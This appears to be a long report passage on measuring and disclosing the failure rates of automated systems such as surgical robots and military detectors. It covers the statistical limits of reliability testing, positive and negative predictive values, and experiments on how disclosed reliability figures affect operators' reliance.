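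In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the levels of reliability such software requires. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, still need too much testing. Another approach has separate teams write several versions of a program so that one can cover for another, but the reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, which they also found problematic. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond what anyone can demonstrate.

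*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

How hard it is to establish a robot's failure rate depends on the target rate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest", but a modest level may sometimes be enough. If surgeons and patients would accept one serious failure in 1,000 operations, the 3,000 trials needed would be expensive but possible. A target of one in a million would take three million trials. Yee and colleagues cite a figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci operations worldwide in 2025, so a one-in-a-million failure that could happen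 in any operation would still occur about three times a year.

One reply to the argument is that engineers usually have evidence besides the test results, because they know how they built a machine and how similar machines have performed. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this prior evidence with the test results. In the simplest version of the calculation, prior evidence works like extra trials. An engineer who has run 300 trials without a failure and wants to claim less than one failure in 1,000 uses would need prior evidence equivalent to another 2,700 trials. Someone with no prior evidence, who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, would give the gallbladder robot only a 53% chance of succeeding on all of the next eight organs.

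Prior evidence can also mislead. The Therac-20's safety record depended on its hardware interlocks, so it was poor evidence of how safe similar software would be without them.

Formal proof could avoid much of the testing, because a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification covers every input. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that such a proof is tractable only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. It's hard to see how anyone would design a surgical robot that way if it learns from thousands of recorded operations, or how they would specify exactly what counts as a well-placed clip.

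Proof may still help with the simple safeguards around a learned program. The rabbit robot could switch on its cutting current only if five conditions held, including that the jaw was closed and an operator's interlock allowed it. Engineers could plausibly prove that the current never comes on while the sensor reads the jaw as open, but they could not prove in the same way that the jaw had closed on the appendix.

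Others would let the evidence build up in use. In staged deployment, a machine starts work where failure does least harm and somebody can step in, and it gets more freedom as its record grows. Strigini and Fenton (1996) wrote in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* that very high dependability could not yet be soundly demonstrated before software went into operation. Operation can supply a lot of evidence quickly. In 2025, surgeons performed about 8,600 da Vinci operations a day, so at that rate a new function used in every operation would pass 3,000 uses within a day. But the first patients bear the risk, and a surgeon who steps in to prevent a failure also keeps it out of the record unless the hospital counts interventions.

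Staged deployment is probably the most promising of these answers for surgical robots, because it tests the machine on the patients it will treat.

### When the work differs from the test

A failure rate from a test applies to the conditions of that test. The rabbit robot had a component that estimated the phase of the operation from the endoscope video. With the endoscope used on the live rabbits, its estimate matched the surgeon's at only 24.6% of control steps, and the robot could operate only because the surgeon set the phase by hand. The gallbladder robot has not yet been tested under this kind of change in conditions. Its developers tried red dye in place of blood and say it still performed well, but a living patient also breathes and bleeds, and tissue can block the camera's view.

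Simulators can overstate how often a robot succeeds. Zbinden and colleagues compared a simulator that generates video of surgery with a real robot doing the same suturing tasks on a practice pad. On average, the simulator's success rates were 14 percentage points higher than the real robot's. When they trained the simulator only on successful attempts, the difference was 32.5 points. The simulator still ranked control programs fairly well, so it is more useful for choosing a program than for telling an operator how often the program fails.

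In war, the enemy has a reason to look for the conditions in which a system fails. Suppose an air-defence system misses 20% of the aircraft that approach from one direction and none of the others. If 5% of the test flights came from that direction, the test would give a miss rate of 1%. An enemy who discovered the weakness would send every aircraft that way, and the miss rate would rise to 20% without any change in the system. More test flights with the same mix of directions would only make the 1% estimate more precise.

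A small test of a medical robot is likely to leave out patients with rare anatomy. If one patient in 50 had a bile duct that the robot could not handle, a test on eight patients would have an 85% chance of including no such patient, and a test on 100 would have a 13% chance. The overall failure rate might look acceptable even if the robot failed on every patient of this kind.

A failure rate measured before a software update may not apply after it. When Yee and colleagues made their robot replan after every movement instead of every three in simulation, the share of runs in which it strained dangerously against the point where the instrument enters the body rose from 19% to 69%. They also found that retraining more of the robot's vision system made its predictions of the surgeon's movements slightly more accurate but made the robot much less safe. A developer who checks an update only by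 its prediction error could therefore approve a less safe robot. Keeping the old software isn't always safer, as the Patriot crew at Dhahran found, but after an update the operator needs to know which version a failure rate describes.

### Reports of harm and the missing count of uses

Once robots are in hospitals, regulators learn of failures mainly through reports, which give the number of failures but not the number of operations. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) covers the 10,624 reports on surgical robots that the FDA's public database received from 2000 to 2013, including reports of 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The annual number of reports had grown about 32-fold since 2006.

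Alemzadeh and colleagues divided the events by the number of robotic operations in the United States, which they took from the manufacturer's reports. They found that the rate of deaths and injuries had stayed roughly level since 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. The raw counts alone make the machine look as if it were rapidly becoming more dangerous. The reports on TruDi have not yet been adjusted for the number of operations.

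Dividing by operations also changes which kinds of surgery look worst. Gynaecology produced 3,194 reports, compared with 464 for heart, chest, head and neck surgery combined. But from 2007 to 2013 the second group had 52 reported deaths per 100,000 operations, compared with 6 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The manufacturer did not publish a count of operations for the second group, so Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated it by subtracting the other specialties from the total.

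Heart operations are more complex, and some of the patients would have died even if no robot had been used, so the difference does not mean that the robot fails nine times as often in heart surgery. Only nine of the 144 deaths appear in reports that describe a malfunction. A manual review of earlier cases found that about a third of deaths were reported as resulting from the inherent risks of surgery, but most reports gave little or no information about the cause.

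Reporting habits also affect the figures. The rate of all reported events, including malfunctions that hurt nobody, averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations up to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that part of the rise came from a 2012 change in how the manufacturer reported broken instrument cables, and from publicity about the robot's safety. The FDA cautions against using the number of reports to judge how rates change over time.

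Reports can also arrive late. The FDA received 996 of the 1,535 death and injury reports in 2013, but the rate by date of operation did not rise to match, so many of those 996 probably concerned operations in earlier years. A count for the most recent year is therefore likely too low.

Some failures never reach the database, even though manufacturers must by law report serious harm, so Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. Their data also end in 2013. Current robots have different software and do different operations, so a surgeon today can't take 83 per 100,000 as their rate.

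## What information should operators be given?

A detector's overall success rate does not show whether it is wrong more often when it gives an alert than when it stays silent. Even a useless detector can have a high success rate. If 2% of passing vehicles are hostile, a detector with a dead battery is right 98% of the time because it never gives an alert.

### Five figures from four counts

Testers can calculate several figures from the same counts of hits (H), misses (M), false alarms (FA) and correct rejections (CR).

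| Figure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | (H + CR) / (H + M + FA + CR) | Share of all answers that are right |
| Hit rate | H / (H + M) | Share of targets that the detector flags |
| Correct rejection rate | CR / (CR + FA) | Share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged |
| Positive predictive value | H / (H + FA) | Share of alerts that are right |
| Negative predictive value | CR / (CR + M) | Share of silences that are right |

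The hit rate and the positive predictive value are both calculated from hits, so people easily confuse them. Testers can measure a hit rate because they know which vehicles on the range are playing the enemy. A crew in the field knows only that the detector has given an alert, and wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the probability that the alert is right.

Getting from one figure to the other takes the base rate. Call the base rate b, the hit rate h and the correct rejection rate c. Hostile vehicles are a share b of the traffic and the detector flags a share h of them, so correct alerts make up b × h of all vehicles. Harmless vehicles are a share 1 − b, and the detector wrongly flags a share 1 − c of them, so false alarms make up (1 − b) × (1 − c). Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts gives:

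Positive predictive value = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alert given a target into the probability of a target given an alert. The same reasoning for silences gives:

Negative predictive value = ((1 − b) × c) / ((1 − b) × c + b × (1 − h))

### One detector on two roads

A hypothetical detector has a hit rate and a correct rejection rate of 95% each, and 1,000 vehicles pass it on each of two roads. On the quiet road, 20 of the vehicles are hostile, and on the road near the front, 300 are.

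| | Quiet road | Front-line road |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles | 20 | 300 |
| Hits | 19 | 285 |
| Misses | 1 | 15 |
| False alarms | 49 | 35 |
| Correct rejections | 931 | 665 |
| Overall success rate | 95% | 95% |
| Alerts that are right | 19 of 68 (28%) | 285 of 320 (89%) |
| Silences that are right | 931 of 932 (99.9%) | 665 of 680 (97.8%) |

A crew on the quiet road that fired on every alert would attack 49 harmless vehicles to stop 19 hostile ones. The detector works as well there as at the front, but the quiet road has 980 harmless vehicles, and the 5% that it wrongly flags outnumber all the hostile vehicles on the road.

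A better hit rate would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 20 hostile vehicles, only 20 of 69 alerts (29%) would be right. The correct rejection rate would have to rise from 95% to about 99.8% for nine in ten alerts on the quiet road to be right.

A second detector could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. If it had the same error rates and examined the 68 flagged vehicles, it would flag about 18 of the 19 hostile ones and two or three of the 49 harmless ones, so about 88% of the vehicles flagged by both detectors would be hostile. A second detector that made the same mistakes as the first, such as identifying a farm trailer as a rocket launcher, would help much less.

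The same arithmetic applies in medicine. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) gives the example of a screening test for bowel cancer. Of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer. The test is positive for 15 of them and for 300 of the 9,970 who do not have it, so only 15 of the 315 people who test positive (about 5%) have cancer.

### When an alert is good enough to act on

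An operator who knows that an alert has a 28% chance of being right still has to decide whether that is enough. The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the alert is right, C_FA the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_miss the cost of ignoring a real target. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Ignoring the alert has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

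(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss, which means p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, it is 90%. By this calculation, acting on an unchecked alert on the quiet road makes sense only if a miss is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. On the front-line road, it makes sense unless a false alarm is more than about eight times as bad as a miss.

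How much a false alarm matters depends on how the operator responds to it. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of AI systems that detect bleeding inside the skull, reports a positive predictive value of 50% to 61% among emergency patients not selected for high risk. It concludes that hospitals can manage this many false alarms because an alert only makes a radiologist look at the scan sooner. Since up to half of these alerts are false, they would be a poor reason to start treatment.

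Often the operator can also check before acting. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, adds this option to the calculation. Suppose that a check costs K and always reveals the truth. Checking is cheaper than acting blindly when K is less than (1 − p) × C_FA, and cheaper than ignoring the alert when K is less than p × C_miss, so the operator should check when

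K / C_miss < p < 1 − K / C_FA

(Schuler's own formula also counts the value of being right.) If either mistake counts as a loss of 100 and a check as a loss of 10, the operator should check every alert whose probability of being correct is between 10% and 90%, which includes the alerts on both roads. Delay adds to K, the loss from checking, so the range shrinks when a missile may be seconds away. Once K reaches 50, no alert is worth checking, and the operator has to act on the alert or ignore it.

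The law of war does not let a commander decide whether to fire by this calculation alone. A commander who valued his own soldiers' lives highly enough could set C_miss at 99 times C_FA, and by the formula he should then fire on anything with more than a 1% chance of being hostile. But the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. So a commander who can feasibly check the target must do so, even if the expected costs favour firing. The protocol does not define the permissible level of doubt as a percentage.

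In medicine, the harm from a mistake falls mainly on the patient. Two patients with the same scan may weigh a needless operation against a missed tumour differently, and a competent adult can refuse an operation even if the doctor's calculation favours it. The calculation also averages over many cases, so a large enough benefit to other patients can outweigh a serious harm to one. A doctor can't use the benefit to others to justify harming that patient without the patient's consent.

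The calculation is still useful for deciding what to disclose. Its p is the positive predictive value, or the corresponding probability when the robot gives no alert. Neither the hit rate nor the overall success rate can replace it.

### What students did with each kind of figure

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three forms of disclosure in a laboratory simulation of drone surveillance. The analysis included 60 university students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while an automated detector searched four photographs from the drones for a person. The detector announced "Danger" when it found one and otherwise stayed silent.

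Students could see only one task at a time, so they had to let the circle drift while they checked the photographs. Each switch between displays took half a second. A round lasted ten seconds, and students could earn up to ten points for tracking and five for detection.

Du and colleagues told one group the detector's overall success rate, another its two predictive values and another its hit and correct rejection rates. They explained the figures, had each student calculate them from sample counts, and kept them on the screen throughout. Every student did 50 rounds with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. The less reliable detector made 13 hits, 2 misses, 11 false alarms and 24 correct rejections. With that detector, the groups did as follows:

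| | Overall success rate | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures the students received | 74% | 54% for alerts, 92% for silences | 87% and 69% |
| Reliance (doing nothing in a silence, without checking) | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Compliance (reporting a threat after an alert, without checking) | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Detection accuracy | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Average score per round, out of 15 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |

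Students given predictive values relied on the detector's silences significantly more than either of the other groups did. The groups did not differ significantly in compliance or detection accuracy. Across both detectors, students given hit and correct rejection rates had significantly lower total scores than the other groups, mainly because they spent too long looking at photographs and lost points on tracking. Total scores did not differ significantly between students given predictive values and those given the overall rate.

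The figures probably explain much of this. A silence was right 92% of the time and an alert 54% of the time, but the overall rate of 74% did not show the difference. The students given hit and correct rejection rates could have worked out both predictive values if they had known that 30% of the rounds contained a threat, but nobody told them. They might have done better with this base rate, and Du and colleagues suggest testing that.

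Schuler later reanalysed the data by student. In the second half of the rounds with the less reliable detector, 14 of the 20 students given predictive values left at least 90% of silences unchecked. Only two of those given the overall rate did so, and five of those given hit and correct rejection rates. In this last group, the number who checked at least 90% of silences rose from six in the first half to 11 in the second. All the students learned after every round whether they had been right, but this feedback evidently did not lead that group to check less.

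When silences look the same to an operator, the operator should check all of them or none, depending on whether a check is worthwhile. Du and colleagues instead treat 84% reliance as close to ideal because it is near 92%, the share of silences that were right. But an operator who checks a random 8% of silences will find only about 8% of the misses. In a later experiment with the same game, Schuler estimated that a student lost about four tracking points by checking and earned at most five for a correct detection. On that estimate, checking is worthwhile only if the detector has at least about a 79% chance of being wrong, so even the students with predictive values checked too often.

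An air-defence crew would have good reason to do the opposite and check the detector's silences. With the less reliable detector, a threat was present during 2 of every 26 silences, or about 8%. A student lost a few points for each, but a crew guarding a barracks could hardly accept that risk if it had any means of checking. The students' high reliance was therefore successful only under the game's scoring. The experiment still shows that people can use predictive values to treat alerts and silences differently, which matters to a crew whatever the consequences of its errors.

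Du and colleagues expect predictive values to help more when threats are present in fewer than 30% of cases, because the detector would then be silent most of the time. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Percentages or counts

Doctors usually learn a test's hit rate and correct rejection rate, called sensitivity and specificity, and have to work out for themselves what a positive result means. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe a study in which 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, who had practised for 14 years on average, estimated the positive predictive value of four diagnostic tests on paper. They received the information for two tests as probabilities and for the other two as natural frequencies, which are plain counts of people, like the 15 and 300 positive results in the bowel cancer example. In probabilities, that example has a base rate of 0.3%, a hit rate of 50%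 and a false-positive rate of 3%.

Of the physicians' answers, 10% were correct and soundly reasoned when the information was given as probabilities, and 46% were when it was given as natural frequencies. Two mistakes were especially common with probabilities. Physicians mistook the hit rate for the predictive value in 18 cases and subtracted the false-positive rate from the hit rate in 20. Natural frequencies make these mistakes less likely because the counts already include the base rate, so the physician only has to divide 15 by the sum of 15 and 300.

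The same confusion occurs in real consultations. One of Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's colleagues visited 20 German health centres as a client and asked what a positive HIV test would mean for a heterosexual man in no known risk group. Fifteen of the 20 counsellors said it was 99.9% or 100% certain that he would be infected. By Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's figures, about two in 10,000 such men would test positive and only one of the two would be infected, so the right answer was about 50%.

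Most people still get Bayesian reasoning problems wrong when the figures are given as counts, or "natural frequencies". Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) discuss a meta-analysis of these problems in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. In an interview, *Why Do We Make Statistics Harder Than They Need To Be?*, Weber gave its results as 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, a questionnaire study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu (2009) found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. An armed force or a hospital can't assume that all its operators are good with numbers.

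It would be safer to calculate predictive values beforehand and give them to operators. The format may then matter less. Schuler gave some students predictive values as percentages and others the same values as frequencies. The two groups' total scores did not differ significantly, although more of the students given frequencies left nearly all silences unchecked. The physicians had a harder task because they had to derive the predictive value themselves.

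One person may not have all the numbers. The manufacturer can measure the hit and correct rejection rates, but the base rate depends on where the machine is working. A hospital can estimate the base rate from its own patients. A military unit may have only its intelligence officers' guess, which the enemy can make wrong overnight. So the manufacturer should supply the hit and correct rejection rates, along with a table of predictive values for several base rates, and the hospital or unit should use the row closest to its own base rate. If the right row is uncertain, operators should see the neighbouring ones too. If the share of alerts that are right could be either 28% or 89%, operators will know they need to check the alerts.

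Knowing at which steps surgeons have most often had to intervene would help the supervisor of a bone-milling robot decide which steps to watch most closely. Predictive values are no use for such a robot because its errors are not errors of detection.

### What should come with the number

Physicians considering AI ask for more than a single score. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, they mentioned error rates, false positives, negative predictive value and reproducibility, and wanted to know how developers had validated the system and what data they had trained it on. Most of this helps a hospital decide whether to adopt a system. Someone already operating a machine also needs to recognise when the published figures no longer apply and to know what to do then.

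A report for the invented vehicle detector might contain the following. All the details are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alerts | Quiet road (about 20 hostile vehicles in 1,000): 19 of 68 alerts are right. Front-line road (about 300 in 1,000): 285 of 320 are right. |
| Silences | Quiet road: 1 unflagged vehicle in 932 is hostile. Front-line road: 15 in 680. |
| Conditions | Daylight, clear air, vehicles within two kilometres. No tests in dust or snow. |
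| Known failures | Flags farm trailers carrying pipes; the alert flickers as the trailer turns. Misses vehicles under netting; no warning sign. |
| Evidence | 4,000 vehicles on a test range, 800 of them playing the enemy. No use in combat. |
| Software | Version 4.2 only. |
| If it fails | Treat a flickering alert as no alert and check with the second camera. In dust, switch off the detector and post a lookout. |

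The conditions need limits that an operator can compare with the present situation, such as a distance, a temperature or a number of hours. A warning of "reduced performance in poor visibility" leaves the crew to decide what counts as poor, much as "very long run times" left Patriot crews in 1991 to guess how many hours were too long. The report should also list conditions that nobody has tested. Otherwise, if it doesn't mention snow, operators may assume that the detector works in snow.

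Known failures are worth listing separately from the rate because they help an operator judge individual alerts. On the quiet road, 49 of 68 alerts are false. Suppose that 30 of the 49 come from trailers carrying pipes, and that the alert flickers for all 30 but never for a hostile vehicle. A crew that knows this sign can dismiss those 30 alerts, which raises the share of correct alerts from 19 of 68 (28%) to 19 of 38 (50%) without any change to the machine. A statement that the detector sometimes confuses civilian and military vehicles would not help the crew judge the vehicle in front of it.

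Operators can use the number of trials to judge how far to trust the rates, and the location of the trials to judge how closely the test resembled their own work.

A report should state which software version its figures describe, so that operators can tell when an update has made the figures out of date. If the maker has no figures for the new version, the report should state this and give the old ones as the best available guess.

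Instructions for handling a failure matter most when the operator has little time, and they can be useful even before the maker understands the fault. The maker of the Therac-25 could have told operators, "If the machine stops with Malfunction 54, do not resume treatment," without knowing what caused the malfunction. But someone must first work out what a safe stop is, which for a surgical robot may mean holding an instrument still rather than letting go of an artery.

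### How much an operator can use

A crew with a minute to decide can't read everything in that table, though all of it is useful to somebody. Makers who fear a lawsuit have a reason to list every conceivable fault, but a crew that has to search forty warnings for the relevant one is little better off than a crew with none. However, a short report may leave out a condition that turns out to matter.

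It is sensible to choose information based on what the operator could do differently with it. A condition or failure mode should be shown during use if the operator can see a sign of it and has time to act. The flickering alert passes this test, but the netting does not, because nothing on the screen reveals a vehicle that the detector has missed. That failure should be covered in planning documents and training, because it matters to the commander who decides whether to post lookouts or rely on the detector at all. Similarly, a hospital needs to know the number of trials before it buys a robot, but a surgeon does not need that number while treating a bleeding patient.

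At the moment of decision, operators usually need only the two predictive values for the present base rate, a warning if conditions have gone outside the tested limits, and the few failures that have a visible sign. The students in Du and colleagues' study managed to use two predictive values in ten-second rounds while doing another task. This modestly supports the idea that trained crews could do the same, though the students were not under fire. A surgeon often has more time and could see the figures for the next step of an operation before letting the robot begin it.

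A list of weaknesses can also distort an operator's judgement. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether having people debug an AI system would help them judge when to rely on it. The researchers found no support for their hypotheses and warn that showing users a system's weaknesses may lead them to rely on it too little. The experiment did not involve weapons or surgery, but the risk seems real for any operator who is told how a machine fails but not how rarely each failure occurs. Stating the frequency of each failure, where it is known, would reduce that risk. "Misses about one vehicle in 20, nearly all of them under netting" is more informative than "may miss vehicles" and less likely to discourage a crew from using a detector that works well on an open road.

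The short version only works if operators are already familiar with the long one. A crew that has practised with recorded false alarms can recognise a flickering alert from one line on a card, without having to work out in combat what the line means. Each new notice should replace the old card, so that nobody has to work out under fire which notice still applies.

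## Do people use a machine better when told how often it fails?

Operators who receive accurate reliability figures may ignore them, or may already have learned as much by using the machine. Researchers can test whether the figures help by giving them to some operators, withholding them from others, and comparing how the two groups use the machine. Du and colleagues compared three kinds of figure, but their study could not show whether receiving figures helps, because every student received a figure of some kind.

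The relevant experiments took place in simulators or on laboratory computers. Some researchers asked people how much they trusted the machine, while others recorded how often people followed it or how well they did the task. A result about trust alone doesn't show that people used the machine better.

### Searching for camouflaged soldiers

In an experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2002, people searched pictures for camouflaged soldiers with help from either another person or an automated aid. Half of them learned how many errors their helper had made. According to Schuler, those who knew this viewed both human and automated help more favourably.

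A year later, Dzindolet and colleagues reported that students at first considered the automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err.

An explanation of this kind gives the cause of errors but not their frequency. Suppose a student learns that the aid can mistake a shadow for a soldier (an invented example). The next error then seems understandable, but the student still doesn't know whether such errors happen once in 10 pictures or once in 100. That may be why the explanation made students trust the aid and rely on it even when they shouldn't have. An operator who is told only why a machine fails could misuse it.

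### A rifle sight that asks "friend?"

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested disclosure on a task much closer to combat, as part of a Canadian research project on how soldiers tell friends from enemies. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises the project. In the device that interested the researchers, a unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

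In the simulation, the aid was always right when it identified a friend. Otherwise it reported the target as unknown. The researchers compared an aid that was 67% reliable, one that was 80% reliable and no aid. These percentages were positive predictive values, so 67% meant about two in three "unknown" targets were enemies. Of the 24 participants, half knew the figure and half had to work it out.

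It is hard to measure reliance in such a task. A soldier who fires on an unknown target may have gone by the aid, by the target's uniform or by both. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at response bias, which is how readily a person fires for a given strength of visual evidence. Let L be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the target's appearance would be if it were an enemy than if it were not. If q is the share of unknown targets that are enemies, a soldier who wants to keep expected costs down should fire when

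L > β, where β = ((1 − q) / q) × (C_FA / C_miss)

Here C_FA is the cost of shooting someone who is not an enemy and C_miss is the cost of not shooting an enemy. If the two costs are equal, the best β is 0.5 for the 67% aid and 0.25 for the 80% aid. The soldier should fire more readily on an unknown target with the better aid, because fewer of its unknown targets are friends. A soldier who ignored the difference between the aids would use the same β for both.

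Experimenters can't observe β directly, but they can estimate it from how often a person shoots enemies and how often the person shoots others. The table shows ideal reliance for a hypothetical soldier who recognises enemies by eye equally well in both conditions, assuming that failing to shoot an enemy is as bad as shooting someone else and that the usual assumptions of signal detection theory hold.

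| | 67% aid | 80% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Best β | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Enemies shot | 90% | 95% |
| Others shot | 30% | 45% |
| Others shot, per 100 unknown targets | 10 of 33 | 9 of 20 |
| Enemies spared, per 100 unknown targets | 7 of 67 | 4 of 80 |

A participant relies on the aid too little if their bias shifts less than this between the two aids, and too much if it shifts more.

Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves, and that those who knew the figure relied on the aid more appropriately. He also reports that people who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were only weakly correlated. He takes this to mean that belief affects reliance through trust. If so, a printed reliability figure might change what soldiers believe about a device without changing how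 they use it, unless it also changes how much they trust it.

This experiment is the best evidence that a stated figure can improve decisions about whether to shoot, but it had only 12 people in each group. "Appropriate" reliance also depends on how heavily the experimenters weighted each kind of error. The ideal soldier in the table shoots 45% of the friends and civilians who fail to answer the better aid, which no army would accept. If shooting a friend counted as nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best β with that aid would be 2.25 instead of 0.25, and the soldier would hold fire unless the target looked more like an enemy than a friend. Neither Bryant nor Schuler reports that the informed participants shot fewer friends.

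In a follow-up published in full in 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson examined how to display the reliability figure. One display was a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. The researchers also compared showing the figure and the aid's answer in a single graphic with showing them separately. Bryant reports that participants told friends from enemies better with the graphic that dimmed and broke up, and that they relied on the aid more appropriately when the answer and its reliability appeared together. A soldier with a separate display has to look in two places and combine what he sees, perhaps while under fire.

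Schuler also lists Walliser and colleagues (2016) among the researchers who found that people used automation more appropriately when they knew its overall success rate.

### Two experiments with little or no benefit

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) had people fly a simulated aircraft, managing fuel, tracking a target and monitoring systems all at once. An imperfect automated aid helped with the monitoring. The researchers told participants the aid's hit rate and compared their results with those of people in an earlier study who had received no figures. According to Schuler, the researchers expected an improvement and found none.

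The kind of figure may explain this, since Wang and colleagues disclosed a predictive value rather than a hit rate. But the two experiments also differed in task, aid and measure of success, so we can't tell whether the choice of figure made the difference. The comparison with an earlier study is another weakness, since the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to disclosure.

Schuler's own experiment is the most detailed comparison of people who were told a machine's reliability with people who were not. In it, 78 university students played the drone surveillance game that Du and colleagues had used. They all had the same detector, which made 40 hits, 10 misses, 20 false alarms and 30 correct rejections over 100 rounds. Its alerts were therefore right 67% of the time and its silences 75%. One group of 26 saw these predictive values as percentages, another saw them as frequencies,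 and the third saw no figures.

| | No figures | Percentages | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed without checking, rounds 1–25 | 33% | 30% | 27% |
| Rounds 51–75 | 48% | 57% | 56% |
| Rounds 76–100 | 55% | 57% | 55% |
| Silences left unchecked, rounds 1–25 | 28% | 29% | 48% |
| Rounds 51–75 | 35% | 50% | 57% |
| Rounds 76–100 | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Average score, rounds 1–25 (out of 375) | 235 | 231 | 242 |
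| Average score, rounds 76–100 (out of 375) | 276 | 280 | 284 |

All three groups followed the detector more and scored better as the game went on. Students given figures levelled off by about the third quarter, while those not given them were still changing in the last. Schuler concludes from the averages that disclosure made people adapt slightly faster, but he reports no statistical test of whether the groups changed at different speeds. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed alerts, how often they did not check when the detector was silent, or their total scores.

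Schuler took the results for the students without figures from an earlier experiment with the same game, so any difference between the two sets of students or sessions could have hidden a benefit or created a false one. Scores also varied widely within each group, and each group had only 26 students, so Schuler could easily have missed a gain of 20 points per quarter, which is much larger than the differences he observed.

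The figures may also have helped little because they were so close to the point where an aid stops being useful. Schuler cites a review by Wickens and Dixon (2007), who used 35 results from 20 studies to compare people working with a diagnostic aid to people working alone. The aid helped on balance when its reliability was above about 70%, and below that people did better without it. Schuler's detector was right exactly 70% of the time, and he acknowledges that students who knew this could still have been unsure whether to follow it.

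The informed students knew how often the detector failed, but nobody had told them when a check was worth making. To work that out, they also needed to know how many points a check would lose them. By Schuler's estimate of the points at stake, checking improved a student's score only if the detector had at least about a 79% chance of being wrong. It was wrong 33% of the time when it gave an alert and 25% of the time when it stayed silent, so the best plan was never to check. Yet in the last quarter even the informed students checked about 40% of alerts.

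Disclosing the error rate may even have slightly increased disuse. Students who were given reliability figures ignored 3% to 7% of alerts without looking at the photographs, compared with 1% to 2% among students who were not given figures. Since two alerts in three were right, a student who did not want to check would have done better to accept the alert. Students who knew that one alert in three was wrong may have felt free to dismiss one occasionally.

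A stated reliability figure probably matters more to people who can't check each alarm. Schuler describes Bliss's (2003) analysis of data from seven earlier studies, which compared people who knew only how reliable the alarms were overall with people who could verify each one. Those who could not verify alarms were much more likely to settle on a fixed habit, usually answering every alarm. Some people ignored every alarm when no more than half were true. Treating every alarm the same way is sensible for someone who cannot tell one from another, but that person needs to know the overall rate of true alarms to choose correctly between answering them all and ignoring them all.

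### When the stated figure is wrong

Manufacturers sometimes overstate how well their machines work, and a cautious one may understate it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, studied both cases. Participants ran a simulated warehouse, matching bar codes and dispatching trucks. An automated aid gave advice on the trucks and was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some participants it was 60% reliable, others 75%, and others 90%. One of the two experiments lasted two days and the other four.

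At first, people expected the aid to be as reliable as the researchers had said. After the first day, the estimates of those who had been told 90% no longer differed from the aid's true reliability. Those who had been told 60% underestimated the aid until the end, even in the four-day experiment.

The groups used the aid about equally, and use generally stayed level or rose with experience, whatever figure people had heard. The effect of understatement therefore can't have lasted mainly because people who distrusted the aid stopped using it and so never saw it succeed. The aid's errors may have stood out more than its successes, so that every error seemed to confirm the low figure. Barg-Walkow and Rogers give no explanation in their abstract.

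If people behave much the same whether they are told a machine is 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, an exaggerated figure does little harm, but an accurate one probably does little good either. Everyone in the experiment received some figure, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. The participants also had days of practice on a task in which mistakes hurt nobody. A crew or surgeon who believes an exaggerated figure may have to make an irreversible decision before experience can correct that belief.

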